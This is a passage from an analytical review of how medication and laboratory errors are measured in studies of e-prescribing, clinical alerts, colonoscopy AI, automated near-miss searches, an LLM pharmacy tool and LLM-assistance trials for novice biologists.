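A children's hospital in New South Wales, Australia, had already decided to install prescribing software, so researchers couldn't keep some wards on paper as a permanent comparison group. Instead, they randomly chose the order in which the wards started. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, in which eight groups of wards switched over at one-week intervals.

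This is a stepped-wedge trial. In the middle weeks, some wards had the software while others still used paper. If a change in the hospital caused more errors everywhere, the rate would rise on the paper wards too, and the researchers could subtract the general trend. They also compared each ward with itself, which helps because wards treat different kinds of patient.

Three pharmacists from outside the hospital looked for errors in 35,260 orders and rated how much harm each error could have caused. The total includes a further sample from a year later, when all of these wards were using the software. In the table, "potentially harmful" means the pharmacists thought the error could cause at least temporary harm that needed treatment.

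| | Paper | First 70 days of software | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 orders | 14.5 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| Adjusted ratio to paper (95% interval) | | 1.05 (0.92 to 1.21) | 0.64 (0.56 to 0.72) |
| Potentially harmful errors per 100 orders | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Adjusted ratio to paper (95% interval) | | 1.62 (1.28 to 2.04) | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.19) |
| Share of errors that staff had noticed | 9.3% | 15.4% | 17.3% |

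The software didn't reduce errors in the first 70 days, and potentially harmful errors rose by 62%. This happened even though prescribers had to complete training before using the system, junior doctors had to show they were competent, and support staff were on the wards during the launch. A year later, errors were 36% lower than with paper prescribing.

Whether a before-and-after study finds a reduction in errors can depend on when the "after" period falls. Westbrook and colleagues note that two earlier studies of prescribing for children found no reduction after six and nine months, while another found one after about 15 months. Some studies in this literature may disagree because they measured the same learning process at different points.

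The randomised part of the trial covers only the first 70 days. After that, every ward in the study used the software, so there was no control group and the favourable result comes from a before-and-after comparison. Westbrook and colleagues kept in close contact with the hospital and knew of no other major medication-safety measure that year, but they acknowledge that something else could have contributed.

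The early results also depend a lot on the statistical model. The raw error rate rose by 21%, and adjustment reduced this to 5%. For potentially harmful errors, the raw rise was 33%, and adjustment increased it to 62%. Some adjustment was necessary, because children in the paper period were younger on average, and randomizing only eight groups of wards can't be expected to even out such differences. The model also treated the software's effect as constant throughout the trial, which is hard to believe because people were still learning the system. In 122 short interviews, doctors and nurses often complained of inexperience in the first weeks but no longer did after six months.

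One kind of error, duplicate orders, was still 1.48 times as frequent after a year as it had been on paper. In a duplicate order, a child has two active orders for the same treatment. A doctor correcting an order would often type a new one and forget to cancel the old one. Orders for some drugs also stayed on paper charts, so a duplicate could be on one system and the original on the other.

The improvement after a year also did not clearly extend to potentially harmful errors. Based on the published counts, less serious errors fell from about 10.9 to 8.4 per 100 orders, while potentially harmful errors fell only from 3.7 to 3.4.

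A panel of clinicians also looked for actual harm during the first part of the trial. It linked 14 errors made on paper and 26 made with the software to harm, or 2.7 and 3.1 per 1,000 patient-days, which were too few to show whether the rates differed. The panel had to rely on staff's written records, and it usually treated a lack of evidence as a lack of harm. It met 12 times, the work lasted from 2019 to 2021, and the researchers didn't have the resources to repeat it for the one-year sample. This is a fairly typical reason why studies count errors instead of harm.

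Counting only the errors that staff catch, as automatic near-miss counts do, can mislead. Multiplying the last row of the table by the error rate gives about 1.4 noticed errors per 100 orders on paper and 2.0 one year after the switch, so noticed errors rose even though the total number of errors fell.

### Errors missing from the checklist

The pharmacists in Australia sorted errors into categories such as wrong dose, wrong route and wrong frequency. Researchers can use these categories to compare two periods, but a wrong dose looks much the same whether the doctor misremembered it or misread the screen, and somebody who wants to fix the software needs to know which happened.

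Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, looked for causes of this kind at a US teaching hospital. They interviewed 32 people, including junior doctors, nurses and heads of pharmacy and computing, and held five focus groups. They followed doctors and nurses at work and watched them use the order-entry system. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of the system's users, which gave some idea of how common each problem was.

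Koppel and colleagues found 22 ways in which the system made medication errors more likely. For example, the screen showed the pharmacy's stock of a drug, and doctors mistook this for guidance on the dose. The system spread a patient's medicines over several screens, which made them hard to see together. Doctors ignored reminders to renew antibiotics because the reminders were on the paper chart rather than in the software. About three-quarters of the junior doctors reported having seen each of these problems, and Koppel and colleagues took this to mean that the problems occurred at least weekly.

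The method doesn't show whether the software did more harm than good. The study didn't compare the software with paper, which causes errors of its own, and a problem that doctors see every week may only rarely lead to a patient getting the wrong dose. The survey also depends on people's memories. One hospital's list may not apply to another system, or even to the same system after an update.

I think interviews and observation are better than any of the methods above for finding out what to count, though. A study that measures only wrong doses and wrong drugs can miss a new problem, or record its effect without the cause. Interviews and observation also take much less work than reviewing 35,000 orders. In the Australian interviews, which were smaller in scale, staff also mentioned mistakes in choosing from drop-down menus, which can't happen on paper.

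### What a dismissed alert means

Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions, meaning they dismiss the alert and proceed with the order. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, an unreviewed preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), reports a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% interval 73.0 to 86.7), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

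The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant alerts start to ignore all of them, including the important ones. This is plausible, but the override rate alone doesn't show it. In the accounting for yes-or-no decisions, an alert is right if the order really is an error. If a share p of the alerts are right, then

override rate = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − m)

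The override rate counts all dismissed alerts together. Some of these alerts were correct, and dismissing them leaves an error in place. Others were false alarms, which a good doctor should dismiss.

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are right. Doctors at the first hospital act on all 200 and dismiss the 800 false alarms. Doctors at the second act on 50 of the right alerts and 150 of the false ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 80%. But if acting on a false alarm spoils a correct order, the alerts prevent 200 errors and cause none at the first hospital, while at the second they prevent 50 and cause 150.

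Telling these hospitals apart requires judging whether each override was appropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Some of that range must be due to differences in the alerts and the judges. The reasons that doctors enter when they dismiss an alert don't help much. "Will monitor" was among the most common, and a doctor might enter it because they have a sensible plan to monitor the patient or because it is the quickest way to close the window. Only five of the 44 studies examined what happened to patients.

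*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and that review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that confusing overrides with alert fatigue can lead to the wrong remedy. If doctors were tired of alerts in general, they should dismiss all kinds at similarly high rates. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alerts may have been badly designed. In either case, showing fewer interaction alerts would help less than making the danger clearer, and it could remove important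 warnings.

They suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. As with the other before-and-after measures here, a change in the patients or the alerts could also change how people respond. The measure is still better than an override rate from a single month, which can't show whether people used to respond differently. But a hospital would have to start judging responses when it installs the software, because it can't easily recover the baseline later.

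### Performance on the days without AI

Before-and-after studies can also test whether the unaided error rate, e, goes up once people are used to an aid.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had an unusual opportunity to measure deskilling. Four Polish clinics began using a polyp detector in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the detector arrived, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after it was introduced. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

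| | Before AI | After AI arrived, detector off | After AI arrived, detector on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share that found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier value (0.53 to 0.89).

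Budzyń and colleagues suggest that, if the detector caused this fall, other trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group were doing worse than they used to. In the later period, switching the detector on seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the doctors had achieved 28.4% before they had it.

The same figures also fit a less worrying explanation, which is that fewer patients had adenomas in the later period. The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, unlike the miss rate in a back-to-back study, so it would then have fallen whether the detector was on or off. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose,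 from 795 before the detector was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and the adjustment for age used only two groups, divided at 60. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so the researchers couldn't fully check whether the mix of patients had changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds general trends and the season as possible causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), was also cautious about blaming AI alone.

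The fall was also very uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, and the men's smaller drop could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the overall fall came from the five women. The clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. This may be because better doctors have more skill to lose, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, as Budzyń and colleagues say.

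Even if AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors who had practised for an average of nearly 28 years probably didn't forget how to recognise a polyp in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the detector made doctors less motivated and focused when it was off. Attention should recover sooner than skill would once the detector is gone.

A Norwegian study tested roughly that. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detector, then with one, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, and the odds of finding such a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first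 (0.76 to 1.12). The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the detector. Their rate was 36.3% after it was removed, but the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the examinations in that phase. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, the odds were almost the same as at the start (1.03 times, 0.79 to 1.34).

These results make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely. They are compatible with the Polish result because the Polish doctors were still using the detector on other days. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may be temporary and disappear once the detector is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the detector than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen's measure leaves out the smallest polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy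 was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063), so any loss there may have been mostly in small growths that the Norwegian study wouldn't have counted.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a Japanese hospital for longer, while they continued to work both with and without a detector, and found no decline in unaided detection over three years. This is closer to the Polish situation, but over three years the doctors could have improved for other reasons, which would hide a loss. The patients may not have been comparable either. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team suggests that unmeasured differences between the patients are the likely reason why the group examined without the detector had 31 invasive cancers and the group examined with it had 16. The team also describes the studies of deskilling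 so far as too different from each other for a definite conclusion.

I suspect that the change in patients and reduced attention each caused some of the Polish fall, but these data can't show how much. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI for set periods in random order. Introducing the detector at different times in different clinics would also have helped. The four Polish clinics all got it within three weeks, so none could serve as a comparison to show whether detection was falling anyway.

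## Near misses counted automatically from records

In the Australian trial, three pharmacists read more than 35,000 orders to find mistakes. Ordering software also logs what each user does, and a computer can search that log for signs that users corrected themselves. Once written, the search can cover millions of orders with little extra work.

The retract-and-reorder measure counts cases in which a clinician places an order for one patient, withdraws it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for another patient within the next 10 minutes. For example, a doctor might order an X-ray in the wrong patient's record, notice three minutes later, cancel the order and enter it again for the right patient.

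### From cancelled orders to wrong patients

The idea developed from a simpler search for drug orders that doctors stopped soon after placing them, described in *Identifying and Quantifying Medication Errors* (Koppel, Leonard and colleagues, 2008). Of the orders stopped within 45 minutes, 66% were inappropriate (95% interval 53 to 77), according to *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023). For orders stopped within two hours, the share was 55% (46 to 64). Many of the other orders were presumably reasonable when placed, since doctors may also stop a drug because of a new test result.

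A cancellation alone doesn't show what was wrong with an order, so Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, also looked at the next order. If the same order reappears under another patient's name, the first one probably went to the wrong patient. Researchers telephoned clinicians soon after the computer flagged an event to ask what had happened, and confirmed 170 of 223 events as wrong-patient orders, or 76.2% (70.6 to 81.9).

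The remaining events were false positives. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who cancels a duplicate order for one patient and then happens to order the same thing for the next. The telephone calls showed that interruptions explained 80.6% of the confirmed errors. Clicking on a neighbouring name in a list explained only 10.6%, although focus groups and surveys had suggested it was the main cause.

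The 76% is the share of flagged events that were errors. It doesn't show what share of all wrong-patient orders the search finds. The search misses an error if the doctor notices it after 15 minutes, a colleague enters the replacement order, or nobody notices it. Garrod and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of automatic searches and found very little information on how clinicians notice their own mistakes.

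Researchers have since adapted the method to other errors by looking for a second order for the same patient with one detail changed. Adelman (2022) reports in *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures* that interviews confirmed 76.7% of flagged wrong doses (71.3 to 81.5), 85.2% of wrong routes (77.1 to 91.3) and 87.3% of wrong frequencies (79.9 to 92.7). In these searches, the first order must be withdrawn within 30 minutes. In Spector's preliminary data on wrong frequencies, extending that limit from 5 to 30 minutes raised the number of events from 6,184 to 13,186 and barely changed the share confirmed (88% and 86%). A trial using the longer limit would need a sample about half as large.

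### Nine reports and five thousand near misses

Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at Montefiore Medical Center in New York placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. The *Measure Worksheet* written for the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of healthcare quality, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. One in 37 hospitalised patients had an order placed for them that was meant for someone else.

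This figure is not directly comparable with the average of nine wrong-patient orders per hospital from voluntary reports, though people often compare them. The nine is an average across 120 institutions in 2003, while the 5,246 is the total for four hospitals at one large centre six years later. It is also unclear what period the nine covers, because the National Quality Forum describes it as a seven-month count and Adelman's report describes it as an annual one. The ratio of the two numbers is therefore weak evidence that voluntary reporting misses more than 99% of these errors.

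Adjusting for two of these differences, the number of hospitals and the length of the study period, lowers the ratio from nearly 600 to about 85. The Montefiore total is about 1,300 per hospital, and nine voluntary reports in seven months is about 15 a year. The adjusted ratio still doesn't account for hospital size. The voluntary reports also covered only medication errors, whereas the automatic search covered all electronic orders. And few people would think of reporting a mistake they fixed themselves within minutes.

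A fairer test of reporting compares it with other ways of finding the same events in the same places. The National Quality Forum cites a 2011 study by Classen and colleagues in which voluntary reports identified only 4 of 393 adverse events (about 1%). This is in line with the low reporting rates in the order-entry studies.

### Two trials with thousands of errors to count

Wrong-patient orders are reported too rarely for most trials to rely on reports. The automatic count allowed Adelman and colleagues to run a trial that randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians in the same four hospitals to three groups. One group had to click to confirm the patient's identity before ordering, another had to re-enter identifying details, and the third ordered as usual. The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions, each a series of orders that a clinician placed for one patient.

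Confirming with a click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entering the details reduced them by 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). Re-entry probably worked better because a busy doctor can click without reading but can hardly type the right details without checking whose record is open. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a later project that introduced re-entry in an emergency department and recorded a 35% fall over eight weeks in a before-and-after comparison.

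Adelman's second trial, *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), tested a US government guide's safety recommendation that software let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. The recommendation was based on the theory that people who switch between records end up in the wrong one. The trial randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one record or four and followed them through about 4.5 million ordering sessions.

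| Sessions with a wrong-patient order, per 100,000 | One record | Up to four | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20) |
| Hospital wards | 185.6 | 185.1 | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.11) |
| Outpatient clinics | 7.9 | 8.2 | 0.94 (0.70 to 1.28) |
| All settings | 90.7 | 88.0 | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.20) |

The limit made no significant difference anywhere. The trial recorded roughly 4,000 events, enough to rule out a reduction of much more than 10%. It provides weaker evidence about the risk of having several records open, because clinicians who were allowed four had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions. If single-record sessions were equally risky in both groups, the confidence interval is still compatible with about a third more risk in sessions with several records open.

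The guide's editors have since dropped the recommendation. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains that the limit also appeared to create new hazards, since clinicians reported getting around it by using a colleague's log-in. Borrowed log-ins could also distort the count. If a doctor places an order under a colleague's name and corrects it under their own, the search will treat the two orders as coming from different people.

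### When people stop noticing their mistakes

A retract-and-reorder event requires a clinician to make a mistake and then correct it. Other people sometimes prompt the correction. A summary of Koppel's study, *Identifying drug orders stopped within 45 minutes of prescribing*, mentions nurses, pharmacists and other doctors. But if nobody spots the error in time, it never enters the count. The number of near misses is therefore

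near misses counted = errors made × share noticed in time

A fall in the count could mean that people are making fewer errors or noticing fewer of them. Random assignment doesn't separate these explanations, because an aid can change both how many errors people make and how many they notice. This table uses invented numbers to compare ordinary work with two aids, one that makes people check less and one that prompts them to look again after ordering.

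| Invented numbers | No aid | Aid that reduces checking | Aid that prompts a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Share noticed in time | 90% | 80% | 98% |
| Near misses counted | 900 | 720 | 980 |
| Errors not noticed in time | 100 | 180 | 20 |

The first aid cuts near misses by 20%, but 80% more errors get past the person who made them. The second aid raises near misses but cuts unnoticed errors by four-fifths. Judged by near misses alone, the first aid would look successful and the second harmful. The Australian hospital's results resembled the second aid's, in that noticed errors rose while the total fell.

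The problem also affects comparisons between hospitals. The National Quality Forum gives rates of 72 to 163 events per 100,000 orders at four institutions. Staff at the hospital with the highest rate may make more errors, or they may catch more of the errors they make.

Spector and colleagues defend near misses as an outcome because they have the same causes as harmful errors and occur up to 100 times as often. The shared causes are a good reason to use near misses in the identity-check trial. A doctor who has to re-enter a patient's details discovers the wrong record before placing an order, so the check acts on the shared cause. The argument is much weaker for an aid that changes how carefully people check afterwards, because an unnoticed error and a near miss may start in the same way and differ only in the checking. A National Quality Forum reviewer similarly objected that the link between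 the measure and errors that reach patients was unclear.

AI advice can also cause false counts in the newer searches for wrong doses and routes, which treat the second order as the correct one. Suppose a doctor orders a correct dose, an AI assistant wrongly objects, and the doctor cancels the order and enters the dose the assistant suggested. The log would show the same sequence as a genuine correction, so the search would count a near miss although the doctor had made a commission error. The count also depends on when advice arrives, because good advice lowers it if given before the doctor signs the order but raises it if given a minute after.

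Researchers can identify some of these misclassified events by interviewing the clinicians. They can also count the errors that other staff catch to detect a change in vigilance. Garrod and colleagues describe a search for orders that staff cancelled and marked as mistakes, regardless of who placed them. In one study that used this search, pharmacists had cancelled nearly half of the medication-ordering errors. If doctors with a new aid correct fewer of their own orders while pharmacists cancel more of the doctors' orders, the doctors are probably checking less.

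Independent reviewers could instead read a random sample of the orders that nobody withdrew. This would work for dosing errors, which are common, but reviewers would have to read a very large number of orders to find wrong-patient errors. If one in ten wrong-patient orders went unnoticed, the Montefiore rate would imply about one unnoticed case in every 16,000 orders.

### Errors that reached the patient

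Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, tried to count the errors that reached patients, which the retract-and-reorder search misses. Among all 293,039 orders for scans involving radiation at a large health system in 2019, the search found 148 near misses. Reports to New York State's system for recording serious incidents listed 3 cases of radiation given to the wrong patient. On these figures, 2% of wrong-patient orders reached the patient.

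This ratio shows why researchers want to use near misses. If it applied to every kind of order, the trial of open records would have had only about 80 errors that reached patients, compared with roughly 4,000 near misses. With so few errors, anything but a large effect would have been hard to detect, even across 12 million orders.

The 2% is very uncertain. It is based on only 3 cases among 151 errors, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. The two counts may also differ in completeness, because a computer searched for the near misses but somebody had to recognise and report each scan of the wrong patient. If staff had reported only one case in ten (an invented figure), the true number would be 30 and the share about 17%. Errors that a radiographer caught just before the scan may be missing from both counts, since the doctor might not have cancelled the order within 10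 minutes.

The ratio also cannot be applied to a clinic that adopts a new aid, because the aid may change the share of errors that people notice. Kneifati-Hayek's method could in principle detect this change. But a health system with three reported cases one year could have six the next by chance, so showing that an aid had doubled the number of reported cases would require data from many years or many hospitals.

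### Prescription directions at Amazon Pharmacy

An early test of a language model in a working pharmacy also used near misses as its outcome. At Amazon Pharmacy, technicians turn a prescriber's directions into plain instructions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A pharmacist then checks the wording and sends back any directions with mistakes. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, counted each direction sent back as a near miss.

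The MEDIC system uses a small language model to extract details such as the dose and frequency from the prescriber's text. Fixed rules then assemble these details into a suggested direction for the technician, and block it if, for instance, the frequency is missing or the route conflicts with a drug database. MEDIC also compares what the technician types with the original and flags differences. It flagged 95.1% of past near misses in a test, but did not perform as well in live use.

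After MEDIC replaced an older system, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%). Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, said near misses "can be used as a proxy for errors" (Stanford University, 2025). Pais and colleagues acknowledge that the live test had the usual limits of a before-and-after comparison. Because it compared MEDIC with other software, it also can't show how technicians would have done without any software.

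This count is more reliable than retract-and-reorder in one respect, because a second person catches the errors. If MEDIC had made technicians careless, pharmacists would probably have sent back more directions, and near misses would have risen. Technicians accepted more of the suggestions with MEDIC and edited them less afterwards. This could mean that the suggestions were better or that technicians checked them less, but the fall in near misses favours better suggestions.

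The pharmacists' vigilance is harder to judge, because they may have found it easier to approve tidy, standardised directions without comparing them with the original. Reduced vigilance could explain the whole 33% fall only if the share of errors that pharmacists caught had dropped by a third, for example from 90% to 60%. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the result. Pais and colleagues had no direct feedback from patients, who might have noticed some of the errors that got through. A second team of pharmacists could have settled this by rereading a random sample of approved directions from before and after the change.

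A later study, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), examined detection directly by comparing how well people and a language model found medication errors, separately and together. The combination detected more errors than either alone, according to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. To calculate a detection rate, researchers must know how many errors there were to find, and the pharmacy's near-miss count lacks that number. The rate may still overstate how much people catch at work, since participants who know they are looking for errors have a reason to stay alert.

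## What has been measured in laboratories

Studies of AI guidance in laboratories have mostly measured whether people finish their tasks, probably in part because laboratory mistakes can be hard to detect. A doctor's order leaves an electronic record and a pharmacist usually checks it, but a laboratory worker who takes the wrong bottle from a shelf may leave no trace of the mistake unless the experiment fails. Researchers have also tested AI models on laboratory hazards, and whether cameras can be used to detect badly prepared experiments. None of this work has yet measured how often people make unsafe mistakes with and without AI guidance.

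### Eight weeks with beginners

The largest randomised trial of LLM guidance in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, and *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is a shorter account by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and any LLM from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using LLMs, and could then attend 39 four-hour sessions.

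The researchers wanted to know whether LLMs help beginners acquire skills that somebody could misuse, so they designed the trial to detect gains in ability, not changes in safety. They gave participants goals but no instructions, and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant. The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Staff tested each sample against fixed criteria without knowing which group it came from. Participants couldn't improve their results by writing better notes, as clinical officers in Kenya perhaps could.

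| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

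The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Only nine people achieved it, four in the LLM group and five in the internet group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. With so few successes, the interval for the LLM group's success rate runs from a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times it.

The statistical test was also one-sided, checking only for better performance in the LLM group. Its P value of 0.76 is therefore no evidence that the LLM group did as well as the other group. Testing the same counts for worse performance gives a P value of about 0.49, so there is no sign of harm, but the trial could easily have missed a large effect in either direction.

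The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the failure rate was 45% without LLMs and 31% with them (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the failure rate was 37.5% without LLMs and 20.3% with them (P = 0.025). Both P values are one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. Participants with LLMs succeeded about six days earlier on average.

In an analysis added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also divided the tasks into steps and found that, for 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the other group had completed the step. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Somebody who never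 starts a task misses every step in it, so if a few more people in one group start a task, that group can be ahead at every step.

### Failed attempts and wrong materials

The trial did record some kinds of error, since each failed attempt was an error by a clear standard. Participants could try as often as they liked. For handling small volumes, the median number of attempts needed to succeed was 5 with LLMs and 8 without. For growing cells, it was 3 with LLMs and 4 without, and for the other tasks it was 2 in both groups. These medians presumably leave out everyone who never succeeded. We also can't tell from a failed attempt what went wrong, or whether the mistake was dangerous or only wasted time.

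In the DNA task, participants had to request specific materials, and these requests come closest to the decisions that medical researchers study. The LLMs often suggested the wrong materials. People with LLMs submitted their first requests sooner than people without, but the two groups arrived at correct requests at similar rates. Some people may have rushed into bad requests because of wrong advice, or they may just have started earlier and learned by trial and error, as the others did later.

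Hong and colleagues kept the chat logs, so a researcher could compare each suggestion with the request that followed to see how often participants accepted wrong advice. This wouldn't quite give the misleading rate, m, because nobody asked participants for their choice before they consulted the LLM, and many beginners may have had no correct choice for the LLM to overturn.

The paper gives no number of spills, contaminated workers or injuries for either group. There may have been none, or the researchers may not have counted or published them. According to Active Site, trained safety officers watched the participants throughout. They presumably stepped in when they saw something dangerous, but the paper doesn't report how often. Even if none of the 77 people with LLMs had an accident, the true risk over the eight weeks could still have been nearly 4% per person.

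Success in these tasks is a poor substitute for such a count. Contamination in a dish of cells will often ruin the sample and show up as a failed attempt, but contamination on the worker's sleeve doesn't affect the sample. Beginners could therefore pass every test with unsafe habits, or fail every test despite being careful.

A fair comparison of accidents should also account for how much work each group did. More people in the LLM group started the tasks, and they got further, so they had more opportunities to spill something. They could have had more accidents in total but fewer per hour of practical work.

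Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys physical skills, such as keeping a sample sterile, better than text does. This is plausible, but growing cells depends heavily on such skills, and it was the task where LLMs seemed to help most. Since the LLM group could also watch videos, using both may have worked better than using either alone. In the LLM group, 40% of participants uploaded no images, so they never used the LLMs' ability to interpret pictures.

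Over the eight weeks, people with LLMs became less convinced that the LLMs were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Those with LLMs had probably seen enough bad suggestions to become wary. Wary people might reject more wrong advice, but also more right advice, and the trial can't show which happened.

These results come from mid-2025 models, which Hong and colleagues supplied without the usual filters for dangerous biological content. Newer models may give fewer wrong suggestions. The participants also worked alone on unfamiliar tasks without a protocol, which is unusual in a real laboratory. A trained technician would make far fewer mistakes unaided, so advice would prevent fewer errors and have more chances to turn a correct decision into a wrong one, as with the expert in the invented example.

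### Three days at Los Alamos

In an earlier and much smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. They had to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a three-day task that each person could try twice.

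Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, the totals rose to four with ChatGPT and three without. Differences of this size between groups of five could easily be due to chance, as Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show how often people would succeed using ChatGPT or the internet without that help.

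Seven people completed every day's work, but a chemical analysis at the end found the protein in samples from only five of them (three with ChatGPT and two without). The daily checks mostly tested whether bacteria had grown, so a participant could pass every check and still end up without the right product.

The paper reports on which day each person failed, but not why, for example whether they misread an instruction, used a wrong material or followed bad advice. Of the six people who failed at the first attempt, five did so on the second day. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and that several observers take notes independently so that a study doesn't depend on what one person sees.

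The study's most useful observation about mistakes came from preparatory sessions, in which a version of ChatGPT that could speak and watch through a camera repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix this, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The red button was confusing, but anyone looking at the machine could see that the advice was wrong. A wrong choice of material is harder to notice, because two clear liquids look the same and both are on the shelf. Wrong laboratory advice probably doesn't mislead people at a single rate, because they will reject some of it as soon as they look at the bench and may not discover other mistakes until the experiment has failed.

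### What models know about hazards

Giving an AI model an exam is much cheaper than watching people work. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) is a laboratory safety exam with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios in which a model has to identify hazards or predict what could go wrong. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios.

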